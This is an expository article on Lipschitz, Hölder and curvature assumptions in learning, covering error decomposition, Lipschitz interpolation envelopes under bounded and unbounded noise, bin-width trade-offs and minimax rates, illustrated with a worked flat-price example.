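# Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions as prior knowledge in learned predictors

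## The gap between a model class and the truth, and what smoothness says about it

In statistics and machine learning, a smoothness assumption is a limit on how fast an unknown function can change as its input changes, adopted before looking at the data. The simplest version, called a Lipschitz condition, caps the function's slope. Such assumptions matter in prediction because a predictor learned from examples has to give answers at inputs that no example covered. If the underlying function changes slowly, an observation at one input limits the values the function can take at nearby inputs.

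The value of a smoothness assumption depends on why a predictor goes wrong. The chosen family of functions may contain nothing close to the truth, or there may be too little data to find its best member. Smoothness assumptions affect these two failures quite differently, and readers often confuse them.

### Where a prediction's error comes from

Take a firm that predicts the sale price of flats from floor area alone. Write X for the area and Y for the price. Two flats of 100 m² rarely sell for the same amount, so no function of area can get every sale right. If a mistake costs the square of its size, the best possible prediction is the average price at each area:

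f*(x) = E[Y | X = x].

This function is the conditional mean, or "the truth" for short. To see why it is best, suppose the firm predicts some number a for flats of area x. The expected squared error is then

Var(Y | X = x) + (a − f*(x))².

The variance does not depend on a, and the squared term is zero exactly when a = f*(x). *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training a second model to predict a first model's errors, uses the same identity to separate the randomness of the outcome from the learner's lack of knowledge.

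The firm does not search through all functions. It settles on a model class H, say all straight lines, and a learning algorithm returns the line that best fits the sales on file. That gives two more functions to keep apart. The best line in the class, h*, has the smallest expected squared error over all the flats that might come to market; nobody can compute it from a finite file of sales. The learned line, ĥ, is what the algorithm returned. The miss on any one sale then splits into noise, approximation error and estimation error, in that order:

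y − ĥ(x) = [y − f*(x)] + [f*(x) − h*(x)] + [h*(x) − ĥ(x)].

In an invented example, areas are spread evenly between 50 and 150 m², and the average price, in thousands of euros, is f* = 300 + 100u − 30u², where u = (x − 100)/50. The average flat then costs 170,000 euros at 50 m², 300,000 at 100 m² and 370,000 at 150 m², so each extra square metre adds a little less than the one before. The best straight line is 290 + 100u, which is 10,000 euros too low in the middle and 20,000 too high at both ends. Suppose a flat of 100 m² sells for 325,000 euros, while the line fitted to the firm's twenty sales predicts 283,000. The error of 42,000 euros consists of 25,000 of noise, 10,000 of approximation error and 7,000 of estimation error.

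Data on more sales would shrink the 7,000 towards zero but leave the 10,000 unchanged. A class of curves with a squared term would remove the 10,000. Because different errors need different remedies, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the phrase "reducible uncertainty" is incomplete unless one names what reduces it, whether data, a larger class, or more computation. Computation matters because training can stop short of the best fit. They count that shortfall separately as optimisation error, but here it is part of the estimation error, since ĥ is whatever training returned.

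At a single input the pieces can cancel. Averages over all inputs behave better. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, write R for a function's expected loss and split the excess over the best possible loss as

R(ĥ) − R(f*) = [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R(f*)],

with the estimation error first and the approximation error second. Neither bracket can be negative. For the flats, R(h*) − R(f*) is 80 in squared thousands of euros, which makes the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the best line and the truth about 9,000 euros.

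The noise is fixed only as long as the inputs are. If the firm adds the neighbourhood to its records, some of what counted as noise becomes learnable, and f* becomes a different function. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, take missing variables of this kind as evidence that noise cannot be perfectly separated from the model's shortcomings.

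### Model uncertainty, and a trap in the vocabulary

We know the gap is 9,000 euros in the example because the example specifies f*. A real firm has no such formula. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines model uncertainty as uncertainty about the right type of model to fit, and hence about the choice of H. Because of this uncertainty, nobody can guarantee that h*(x) = f*(x). In terms of the decomposition, model uncertainty means not knowing how large the approximation error is, even if it is tiny.

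Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey uses "approximation uncertainty" for the discrepancy between ĥ and h*. Learning theory calls that discrepancy the estimation error and reserves "approximation error" for the gap between h* and f*, so a reader who moves from the survey to a textbook can confuse the two.

Textbooks disagree among themselves as well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define the approximation error as the whole expected loss of the best function in the class, noise included, and mention in a footnote that other writers subtract the noise. If individual flats scatter around the average price with a standard deviation of 30,000 euros, the best line has an approximation error of 980 by their definition and 80 by the one used here. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, widen "model uncertainty" to include estimation bias, the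 systematic part of the distance between what training returns and h*, and use "estimation uncertainty" for the variation that remains. Alamri and colleagues complain that the literature uses such terms inconsistently and conflates approximation error with bias. The complaint is fair. Bias is the average error of an estimate over repeated samples, and for the prediction at x it has two parts:

E[ĥ(x)] − f*(x) = [h*(x) − f*(x)] + [E[ĥ(x)] − h*(x)].

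A class with no approximation error at all can still give biased predictions.

Most uncertainty estimates leave out model uncertainty by assuming that f* lies in H. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that there is a practical alternative, because one would have to weigh whole classes against each other instead of functions within a class. If the class is rich enough that h* is nearly equal to f*, as with neural networks, model uncertainty nearly disappears, but estimation error is large, especially where data are sparse. A smoothness assumption, by contrast, is a claim about f* itself, so whether it holds does not depend on the class the analyst picks.

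### Three ways to make "smooth" exact

A function f satisfies a slope bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x',

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·|x − x'|.

The number L, also called a Lipschitz constant, has units. In the flat example, the average price rises by 3,200 euros per extra square metre at 50 m² and by 800 at 150 m², so L = 3,200 euros per m² is a valid bound. With this bound, a 10 m² difference in size changes the average price by at most 32,000 euros. With several input features, a distance replaces |x − x'|, and the choice of distance becomes part of the assumption.

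The function |x| satisfies the bound with L = 1 despite its corner at zero, because the condition limits the slopes of lines through pairs of points on the graph and does not require a derivative. The function x² fails it on the whole line, since between x and x + 1 it rises by 2x + 1, which eventually exceeds any L. Between 0 and 10, however, x² satisfies the bound with L = 20. Any function with a continuous derivative on a closed interval satisfies the bound for some L. So saying that a function has a slope bound excludes rather little unless the value of L is also given.

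Hölder smoothness loosens the condition with an exponent α between 0 and 1:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ M·|x − x'|^α.

The Hölder condition |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M|x − y|^α is the slope bound when α = 1. A smaller α permits steep rises over short distances. The square root on [0, 1] satisfies the condition with M = 1 and α = 1/2, but it has no slope bound because its slope grows without limit near zero. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 fails the condition for every α > 0. As two inputs on either side of the jump move together, the difference between their outputs stays at 1 while the bound shrinks to zero.

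A curvature bound C limits the change in the slope instead of the change in the value:

|f'(x) − f'(x')| ≤ C·|x − x'|.

For a function with a second derivative, this means |f''| ≤ C. The function x² satisfies this bound everywhere with C = 2, although its slope is unbounded. The slope of |x| is bounded, but |x| fails the curvature bound because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. So on the whole line, neither a slope bound nor a curvature bound implies the other. For the flats, C is 24 euros per m² for each extra square metre. A curvature bound alone does not limit how much prices can change between 50 and 60 m², because a straight line of any steepness has zero curvature. It becomes useful once data have constrained the slope. Hölder classes of order between 1 and 2 lie between the two conditions. They bound the change in slope by a constant times the distance between inputs raised to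 a power between 0 and 1.

### Why a smaller class is never closer to the truth

Removing the less smooth functions from a model class H cannot bring its best function closer to the truth f*, even when f* is smooth. If H₁ is a subset of H₂, the best function in H₁ also belongs to H₂, so the best function in H₂ is at least as close to f*. Removing functions from a class therefore either leaves the approximation error unchanged, as when a best function remains, or increases it. Equivalently, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note, enlarging a class can decrease the approximation error.

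For the flats, limiting the slope can leave the gap to the truth unchanged or widen it. The best line rises by 2,000 euros per m², so a limit of 3,200 changes nothing. If the firm admits only slopes of at most 1,000, the best remaining line is 290 + 50u, and the typical gap grows from 9,000 euros to 30,000.

Imposing a true assumption can still widen the gap between a model class and the truth. If we replace the lines with step functions that assign one price to each band of 10 m², the best of them has a typical gap of about 6,000 euros. The truth satisfies the slope bound of 3,200 euros per m², but imposing that bound on the step functions rules out every one that has a jump, because a jump violates any slope bound. Only the constant functions remain, and the best of these, 290,000 euros for every flat, has a typical gap of about 58,000 euros.

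A firm that knows the true bound L, and nothing else about f*, can put an upper limit on the approximation error of the step functions. Average prices cannot move by more than 32,000 euros within one band, which limits how badly the best step function can fit. The approximation error is still 6,000 euros, but model uncertainty has shrunk because the firm previously had no limit on that error.

A true assumption also rules out candidates for the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain this with the version space, which, for noise-free observations, is the set of all functions in H that agree with every observation. The possible answers at a new input are the values those functions take there. In their illustration, a learner has to recover an unknown rectangle from points labelled inside or outside. If only rectangles parallel to the axes are admissible, the labelled points determine the answer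 at two of three new points, but if tilted rectangles are also admissible, the same data leave all three undetermined. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) state the general rule in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*: the larger the class, the weaker the prior knowledge, and the more data it takes to resolve the uncertainty. A version space presupposes that f* is in H. If the real rectangle is tilted but the learner admits only axis-parallel ones, both determined answers may be wrong without any sign of it in the data.

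A true smoothness assumption can make a rich class learnable. The class of all functions has no approximation error, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that no algorithm can learn the class of all yes-or-no functions over infinitely many possible inputs, which is one reason some assumption is unavoidable. If we keep only the functions no steeper than L, and f* is one of them, the approximation error stays at zero. The estimation error, which did not have to shrink before, now shrinks as data accumulate over a limited range of inputs.

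To price a flat of 100 m², the firm averages fifty sales of flats between 98 and 102 m². With L = 3,200, the true average price at each of those areas lies within 6,400 euros of f*(100). Averaging fifty sales cuts the scatter from 30,000 euros to about 4,200, and using flats of slightly the wrong size adds an error of at most 6,400. Without a slope bound, or something like it, the firm could not know how relevant a sale at 99 m² is to the price at 100 m². Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe the general principle as giving similar outputs to similar inputs, and add that learning becomes very difficult or even impossible where it fails.

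Smoothness in the truth doesn't help a method that makes no use of it. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, every input has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. This probability is the same everywhere, so the truth is as smooth as it can be. A rule that copies the label of the single nearest example is still wrong about 18 per cent of the time, however many examples it has, because it copies the noise in the labels too, while the best possible rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the nearest k examples approaches that 10 per cent, provided k grows with the sample but more slowly than the sample does. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such voting reaches the best possible error rate in the limit for every distribution, smooth or not. A bound on the slope adds a guarantee at a finite sample size.

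Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, study classes so large that performance on the sample does not reliably indicate true performance for all members at once. They analyse a method that relies more on the data and less on decisions made in advance, and they demonstrate its merits under several conditions, one of which is similarity of nearby points.

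### The truth's smoothness and the predictor's

Everything above depends on distinguishing a slope limit on f* from the same limit on ĥ. Whether f* has slope at most L depends on the housing market, not on the firm, whereas an engineer can build ĥ to have slope at most L. A jagged step function can be a good estimate of a smooth truth, and a slope-limited curve can run straight through a real jump in prices, such as one at 90 m² where a tax surcharge begins. The curve will then be wrong on both sides of the jump, and its smoothness is no evidence that the jump isn't there. When H consists of all functions with slope at most L and f* is one of them, both f* and ĥ satisfy the limit. The constraint then adds no approximation error, which is perhaps why people so easily confuse the two claims.

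In practice the constraint on the predictor is often implicit. Lahlou and colleagues note that weight penalties, early stopping and the training algorithm itself limit which functions a neural network can reach, even if the full class contains the true function. Jiménez and colleagues show how this affects uncertainty estimates. They generated data from the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), whose slope exceeds 800 near x = 0 and stays below 7 beyond x = 0.4, and added noise that is close to zero on the left and grows to the right. They then trained a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that differ only in details such as their random starting points, and used the disagreement among the networks to measure what the ensemble had failed to learn.

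On the left side of the range, regularisation kept the networks from recovering the curve. They still disagreed little there, because they all missed in much the same way. The misfit was counted as noise instead, so the noise estimate was far too high in a region with almost none. A user would wrongly conclude that outcomes there are inherently unpredictable and that better modelling is pointless. The test curve is artificial and was chosen to be hard, but Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern on a real regression dataset and with other methods. The mechanism is also general, because the spread among predictors that share a constraint cannot include the error that the constraint causes.

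They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or domain knowledge. A bound L on the slope of f* is one form of domain knowledge. With L and a few observed values, we can calculate how high or low f* can be at every other input, whichever predictor the firm has trained.

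## How a slope limit turns data into a range for the unknown function

Suppose the firm knows that flats of 90 m² sell for 278,800 euros on average, and that average prices never change by more than 3,200 euros per square metre. The average at 100 m² is then within 32,000 euros of that figure, between 246,800 and 310,800. If the firm also knows that the average at 110 m² is 318,800 euros, the average at 100 m² must also be between 286,800 and 350,800. It therefore lies where the two ranges overlap, between 286,800 and 310,800 euros. In the invented housing market the true figure is 300,000.

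Lipschitz interpolation involves nothing more than this. Control engineers call it nonlinear set membership, and Calliess (2018), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, calls a more general version kinky inference.

In symbols, take an observation y_i at the input x_i, free of noise for now, and write d(x, x_i) for the distance between two inputs. A slope bound L limits f*(x) to values between y_i − L·d(x, x_i) and y_i + L·d(x, x_i). Plotted against x, these values form a cone that starts at the observed point and widens on every side. Each observation has its own cone, and the truth has to stay inside all of them. Their intersection is the envelope, with edges

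upper(x) = min_i (y_i + L·d(x, x_i)),
lower(x) = max_i (y_i − L·d(x, x_i)).

Suppose the unknown function f* passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0), and we want to bound its value at x = 2. With a slope limit of L = 2, the first point allows values from −4 to 4, the second from −1 to 3 and the third from −2 to 2, so f*(2) lies between −1 and 2. With L = 1, the three ranges narrow to −2 to 2, 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, so f*(2) lies between 0 and 1.

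### Why the range cannot be narrower, and why the midpoint is the best guess

The overlap shows that f* cannot lie outside the envelope, but not that every value inside is possible, since a value might fit each observation separately without belonging to any single function that fits them all. A function is permitted if its slope never exceeds L and it passes through every observation. The upper edge is permitted. It is the minimum of the functions y_i + L·d(x, x_i), and because each of these has slope at most L, so does their minimum. It also equals the observed value at each observed input, provided that no two observed values differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. The lower edge is permitted by the same argument.

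Any weighted average of the edges, t·upper(x) + (1 − t)·lower(x) with t between 0 and 1, also passes through every observation and has slope at most L, so it is permitted too. As t goes from 0 to 1, its value at x takes every number between lower(x) and upper(x). With L = 1, t = 0.3 gives a permitted function with the value 0.3 at x = 2. Excluding any value in the envelope therefore requires a further assumption.

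The midpoint of the range is the guess with the smallest worst-case error, because the true value may lie at either edge. For L = 1 at x = 2, the range runs from 0 to 1, so a guess of 0.5 can be wrong by at most 0.5, while a guess of 0.8 could be wrong by 0.8. The same argument holds at every input, so the midpoint curve has the smallest worst-case error whether we measure error by its largest value or by its average over inputs. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, proved both this and the tightness of the edges for observations with bounded noise.

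With L = 1, the midpoint curve for the three points rises to 1 at x = 1, stays there until x = 1.5, falls to 0 at x = 2.5 and then stays at 0. The envelope has no width between x = 0 and x = 1 because the observations at those two points differ by exactly as much as the bound allows, so the true function must be a straight line between them.

The formulas for the edges of the range go back to McShane and Whitney, who used them in 1934 to extend a function from a few points to a whole space without making it steeper. Milanese and Novara brought the idea to engineering to predict systems such as an electric water heater without first guessing whether a polynomial, a neural network or something else described them. *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions* (Beliakov, 2006) presents an efficient algorithm for scattered data with several input features. There is nothing to train, because each prediction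 is a pass through the data with additions and comparisons.

The envelope also limits the error of predictors built in other ways. The best straight line for the flats gives 290,000 euros at 100 m². The two known averages put the true average between 286,800 and 310,800, so the line is at most 3,200 euros too high or 20,800 too low. The line is in fact 10,000 euros too low there, but the firm can work out both limits without knowing that.

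### What the data can refute

A slope bound can be too small for any function to fit the data. With L = 0.5, the function's value at x = 0.5 must be at most 0.25 to fit the point (0, 0) and at least 0.75 to fit the point (1, 1). No value satisfies both, so no function with slope at most 0.5 passes through both points.

One has to look in the right place to notice. At x = 2 the same formulas return a perfectly ordinary answer:

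| Slope bound L | Range at x = 2 | Midpoint | Do the three points allow this L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | no |

With L = 0.5, the range at x = 2 shrinks to a single value, so looking only there would suggest complete certainty. A reliable check compares every pair of observations and rejects L if any two values differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. The table also shows that changing L can change the width of the range without changing the prediction.

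Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the true function runs in straight lines through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1.5) and (3, 0). Its steepest slope is 1.5, between the last two points. If nobody has observed x = 2, the three remaining points are consistent with L = 1, and the method gives a range of 0 to 1 at x = 2, where the true value is 1.5. No further calculation on those three points can expose the mistake, because functions with slope at most 1 do pass through them. A fourth observation at x = 2 would expose it. Milanese and Novara, citing Karl Popper, make the same point about their own test, that assumptions consistent with the current data may be contradicted by future data. The guarantee therefore depends on getting L from a source other than these observations, such as physics or knowledge of the market.

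### Noise with a known limit

If every observation may be wrong by up to e in either direction, the upper edge of each cone moves up by e and the lower edge moves down by e. With L = 1 and e = 0.25, the range at x = 2 becomes −0.25 to 1.25, and the midpoint stays at 0.5.

Noise also makes assumptions harder to refute, because two observations may differ by L times their distance plus 2e. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) ruled out L = 0.5 when they were exact. With e = 0.25 they no longer do, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 equals the difference between their values. So data can only rule out combinations of a slope bound and a noise bound. Milanese and Novara compute, for each assumed noise level, the smallest slope bound that the data do not contradict. They then choose a pair whose slope bound is above that minimum.

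More data narrow the range by supplying readings very close to x whose noise is almost −e or +e. If the noise is almost −e, adding e to the reading gives nearly f*(x). The upper edge is a minimum, so this single reading pulls it down almost to f*(x). A reading with noise near +e raises the lower edge in the same way. The range therefore depends on the most extreme readings, whereas the firm that averages fifty sales uses all of them.

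Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, proved that as readings accumulate, the probability that the midpoint curve is off by more than any fixed amount, anywhere in a bounded region, falls to zero. The proof assumes that the inputs gradually fill the region, that L is at least the true steepest slope, and that the noise is independent from one reading to the next, stays between −e and +e, and has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to either limit. The midpoint can be computed without knowing e, because widening both edges equally leaves their average unchanged.

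How fast this happens depends on how often the noise comes close to its limits. Huang and colleagues describe this with a number η: the chance that the noise lies within a small distance ε of a limit is at least proportional to ε^η. For uniform noise, where all values between the limits are equally likely, η = 1. For noise whose density falls in a straight line to zero at the limits, η = 2. A larger η means that extreme readings are rarer. For a function with a slope bound and d input features, the largest error of the midpoint curve after n readings shrinks at least as fast as

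(log n / n)^(1/(d + η)).

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^(d + η) times as many readings. With one feature (d = 1), that is 4 times as many for η = 1, 8 times for η = 2 and 16 times for η = 3.

Methods that average nearby readings have the exponent 1/(d + 2), and a rough calculation shows why the faster method changes at η = 2. A window of radius h around x holds roughly n·h^d readings, so the noise left in their average is about 1/√(n·h^d). The most extreme reading in the window comes within a distance δ of the noise limit, where n·h^d·δ^η is about 1. If η = 2, δ is also about 1/√(n·h^d). When η is below 2, the extremes are more informative than the average and Lipschitz interpolation is eventually faster, while averaging is faster when η is above 2. Nobody has proved that Lipschitz interpolation's rate is the best possible in this setting, though for uniform noise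 its exponent matches the known optimum for average error.

The proof requires symmetric noise limits, even if the noise averages zero. If the noise averages zero but ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, the midpoint curve settles 0.2 above the true function. Using separate upper and lower limits corrects this, if the analyst knows them. The range also depends on an accurate value for the noise limit e. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues used noise between −0.5 and 0.5 but drew the envelope with an assumed limit of 0.7. That envelope will never be narrower than 0.4, however many readings one collects. With the exact limit, both edges converge to the true function as fast as the midpoint does.

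### Noise without a limit

Errors in sale prices have no such limit, because buyers occasionally pay far too much. If the noise is Gaussian, no finite e covers every reading, so the envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the function. If we set e to 3 standard deviations, about three in 1,000 readings will still fall outside that limit. Those readings are the most likely to set the envelope's edges, because the edges are a minimum and a maximum over the readings. For example, a reading that is 4 standard deviations too low puts the upper edge below the true function near that reading's input.

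Noise also makes the predictions worse. A curve that passes through every noisy reading is wrong at each observed input by exactly the noise there. Its largest error therefore grows without limit as Gaussian readings accumulate, as Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*. The largest error is typically 2.7 standard deviations among 100 readings and about 5 among a million. Keeping L fixed stops the midpoint curve from following every reading, but two extremes, one from above and one from below, still determine each prediction. If the noise has a long tail on one side only, the two extremes do not cancel, and more data push the prediction further from the truth.

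Hong and colleagues repair the method by averaging readings before they build the cones. They split the readings into two blocks and use the inputs in the first block as reference points. They replace the observed value at each reference point with the average of a fixed number of readings from the second block whose inputs lie nearby, then apply the usual midpoint formula to these averages. For a function with L = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, "nearby" means within 0.05, and they average 100 readings. Moving by 0.05 changes the function by at most 0.05, and averaging 100 readings cuts the noise to a tenth.

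The theorem bounds the error at every input simultaneously, and the number of readings it requires grows like (1/ε)^(d + 2) for a target accuracy ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for ordinary averaging, but the constants are large. For inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the theorem requires about 650 reference points and 4,000 readings to average. It then guarantees, with 95 per cent probability, an error of at most 0.33 for a function that can vary by no more than 1 over the interval.

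*Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (Balázs, 2025) handles noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian. It fits a difference of convex functions and penalizes steepness, so the analyst doesn't need to know the slope limit L beforehand. The method reaches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Hong and colleagues object that its fitted function can grow steeper as data accumulate, whereas the slope of theirs never exceeds the L that the analyst sets.

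The method with the smallest worst-case error does not always have the smallest typical error. Hong and colleagues also compared the plain midpoint formula with ordinary neural networks on smooth, noise-free functions of two features, using 50 training points and a slope bound estimated from them. Over 20 runs, the formula's mean squared error was about 0.0026, while the smaller network's was 0.00006, about forty times lower. The midpoint minimizes the error on the worst function that the slope bound permits, and the test functions were not close to that worst case.

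### Distance from the data

To the right of the last observation in the three-point example, the range widens steadily. With L = 1 it is −1 to 1 at x = 4, −2 to 2 at x = 5 and −10 to 10 at x = 13, while the midpoint stays at 0, the last observed value. A fitted straight line or a neural network would also produce a number at x = 13, usually with no sign that it is a guess, whereas the width of the range shows how far the prediction is from the data.

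At any input, the midpoint's error is at most L times the distance to the nearest observation. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, gives the largest such value over the region of interest as the best guarantee available. This guarantee depends only on where the observations are, so a firm can calculate it before collecting any prices. With exact averages every 20 m², no size is more than 10 m² from a known one, so the guarantee is 32,000 euros. The bound is often tighter once the values are known. At 100 m², the midpoint was within 12,000 euros of the true average, because the average price rose by 40,000 euros between 90 and 110 m², out of the 64,000 that the slope limit allowed.

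Extra knowledge about the function narrows the range and matters most far from the data. Calliess lets the analyst add fixed limits. If the function in the first example cannot be negative, the range for L = 2 at x = 2 becomes 0 to 2, and the midpoint moves from 0.5 to 1. Beliakov's 2026 software handles functions that only increase. If the firm knows the average prices at 90 and 110 m², the slope bound alone puts the average price at 130 m² between 254,800 and 382,800 euros. If larger flats never cost less on average, the lower end rises to 318,800 euros.

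Milanese and Novara first fit a rough model, then apply the envelope only to the residual. Once the firm subtracts the best straight line, which rises by 2,000 euros per square metre, the residual changes by at most 1,200 euros per square metre. The range at 130 m² is then 334,800 to 382,800 euros, which includes the true average of 349,200. Its midpoint follows the line's trend instead of staying at the last known price. But this version assumes prices rise by at least 800 euros with every extra square metre. If they stopped rising at 110 m², the true average at 130 m² would be 318,800 euros, which is outside the range.

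Maddalena and Jones (2019), in *Learning Non-Parametric Models with Guarantees*, replace the midpoint curve, which has corners, with a smooth one because many automatic controllers need to compute gradients. Beliakov's software can also use different slope bounds in different regions, so that one steep stretch does not widen the range everywhere.

With many input features, most inputs are far from the nearest observation even when there are thousands of observations, so the ranges become very wide. Sabug and Kerrigan (2026), in *Direct Inference on Admissible Sets (DIONA)*, tested the method on six standard functions with three to eight features, using 500 to 2,000 observations per feature. On the functions with six and eight features, the ranges always contained the true value, but the typical range was wider than that value's magnitude. Some of that width arose because Sabug and Kerrigan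 estimated the slope bound from the data and multiplied it by 2.5 as a precaution.

Their own method limits how fast the curvature can change. Without noise, its range shrinks with the cube of the distance to the surrounding observations, so halving that distance cuts the width to an eighth, compared with a half under a slope bound. In the tests, its ranges were consistently narrower, and they contained the true value at more than 95 per cent of inputs for four of the six functions. The formal guarantee requires the true limits on curvature and noise, but the tests used estimates. With noise added, the ranges contained the true value much less often for two of the functions, and the method was no longer more accurate.

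## How smoothness limits a simple model's error and sets the speed of learning

A slope bound also limits the error of predictors chosen from a model class, and step functions are the simplest class to work through. Let the input run from 0 to 1 and divide this range into bins of width h. A step function assigns a single number to each bin. Suppose the truth f* has slope at most L. Two inputs in the same bin are at most h apart, so the highest and lowest values of f* in that bin differ by at most L·h. The number halfway between them is within L·h/2 of f* everywhere in the bin. If we choose the number this way in every bin, the resulting step function g satisfies

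|g(x) − f*(x)| ≤ L·h/2 for every x.

A model that predicts one constant in each bin of width h cannot guarantee an error below L·h/2 for every function with slope at most L. For example, f*(x) = L·x rises by L·h across a bin, so any constant misses it by at least L·h/2 at one end.

Training on squared error moves a predictor's output in each bin toward the average of f* there rather than the halfway number, but the same limit holds. Inputs in a bin are on average h/2 from either edge, so the bin's average differs from f* at the edge by at most L·h/2. At the centre the average distance is h/4, and the limit falls to L·h/4.

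In the flat example, with L = 3,200 euros per square metre, the best step function with bands of h = 10 m² is within 16,000 euros of the true average at every size. Its largest error is 15,600 euros, at 50 m². Its root-mean-square error is 6,000 euros, below the bound of L·h/√12, or about 9,200 euros.

The limit for a bin depends only on how steep f* is inside that bin. *Pointwise convergence of purely random partition estimators* (2026), which studies averages over randomly drawn cells, bounds the error using this local slope. Between 140 and 150 m² the average price rises by at most 1,040 euros per square metre, so a firm that knew this could lower its limit there from 16,000 to 5,200 euros.

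### Choosing the width of the bins

Now suppose we have n readings, spread evenly over the range, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. A bin holds n·h readings. Their average has a standard deviation of σ/√(nh), which is the estimation error. With evenly spread inputs, the expected value of this average is almost exactly the average of f* over the bin, so the only bias left is the approximation error. The expected squared error at any input is at most

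L²h²/4 + σ²/(nh).

Narrower bins shrink the bias term and enlarge the noise term. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, L²h/2 = σ²/(nh²), which gives

h³ = 2σ²/(nL²).

For L = 1, σ = 1 and n = 2,000, this gives h = 0.1. Each of the ten bins holds 200 readings, the bias is at most 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.071, and the total error is at most about 0.087. Using fifty bins would reduce the maximum bias to 0.01 but raise the standard deviation to 0.16. With two bins, the standard deviation would be 0.03, but the bias could reach 0.25.

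With eight times the data, or 16,000 readings, the best bin width halves to 0.05. The bias limit falls to 0.025, the standard deviation to 0.035 and the total to 0.043, half of what it was. In general the total is about 1.09·(Lσ²/n)^(1/3). An ordinary average of readings of one quantity needs only four times the data to halve its error. The binned model needs eight times because part of the new data goes toward narrowing the bins.

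Castro (2011), in *A Simple Regression Problem*, uses a cruder bias limit of L·h in the same balance and gets the same rate. Chen (2025), in *Nonparametric Regression*, gets the rate for random inputs, provided no part of the range is nearly empty.

The cells need not be equal intervals. *Revisiting local regression* (2026) shows that for general cells the bias at x is at most the largest change in f* between x and any other point in its cell, while the noise falls with the square root of the number of readings in the cell. The shape of a cell therefore matters when there are two or more features. A cell measuring 0.5 by 0.02 has the same area as a square of side 0.1, so it holds about as many readings, but its longest side is five times as long, so the limit on its bias is five times as large.

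The best bin width depends on L, so a wrong L leads to both a poor choice of width and a wrong error estimate. Suppose the analyst assumes L = 1 when the true slope reaches 4. With h = 0.1, the bias can reach 0.2 and the total error 0.21, instead of the expected 0.087. With the correct L, the analyst would have used bins of width 0.04, for a total error of about 0.14. The fitted function still approaches the truth as data accumulate, because the formula keeps narrowing the bins, but at every sample size the worst-case error is about 2.4 times what the analyst believes. A confidence interval based only on the standard deviation of 0.071 would leave out the bias.

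Overestimating the slope does less harm. If the analyst assumes a maximum slope of 4 and the true slope is at most 1, the bins are narrower than necessary and the total error is about 0.11. The stated error of 0.14 is then too high, but it is still a valid upper bound.

### The fastest possible rate

A cleverer method might reduce the error, but not by much. Suppose f* is zero except for a triangular bump in each of the ten bins, 0.05 high, with sides of slope 1. Each bump points either up or down, and each bin has 200 readings. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, even the best test, which uses the bump's exact shape and position, gets the direction wrong about 34 per cent of the time. Ignoring the bumps produces an error of 0.05 at each peak, and no method can do much better than that. With 16,000 readings, the best test has the same 34 per cent error rate for bumps half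 as wide and half as high, each with 800 readings. So the unavoidable error also halves when the data grow eightfold.

Statisticians call the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve the minimax error, and the speed at which it shrinks the minimax rate. For s bounded derivatives and d input features, Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that under suitable conditions this rate is

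n^(−s/(2s + d)).

A slope bound is the case s = 1, and a curvature bound is the case s = 2. For the largest error over a region, rather than the typical error, n/log n replaces n in the rate.

The earlier balance between bias and noise explains the formula. The model divides the input space into cubes of side h and fits a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each, instead of a constant. With one feature and a curvature bound C, f* stays within C·h²/8 of its tangent line at the centre of a bin, so the bias shrinks with h² instead of h. For s derivatives it shrinks with h^s. A cube holds about n·h^d readings, so the noise in the fit is about 1/√(n·h^d). Bias and noise balance when h = n^(−1/(2s + d)), and the error is then about n^(−s/(2s + d)).

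A curvature bound does not help step functions, because a constant misses a sloping function by about half the slope times h, however straight the function is. Averaging over a window centred on x avoids this in the middle of the range, where the errors from the two sides largely cancel. Near the ends the window is lopsided, so the errors cancel less. Chen therefore recommends fitting a line to the readings near x. This fit has a bias proportional to h² and reaches the rate n^(−2/5) for s = 2 and d = 1.

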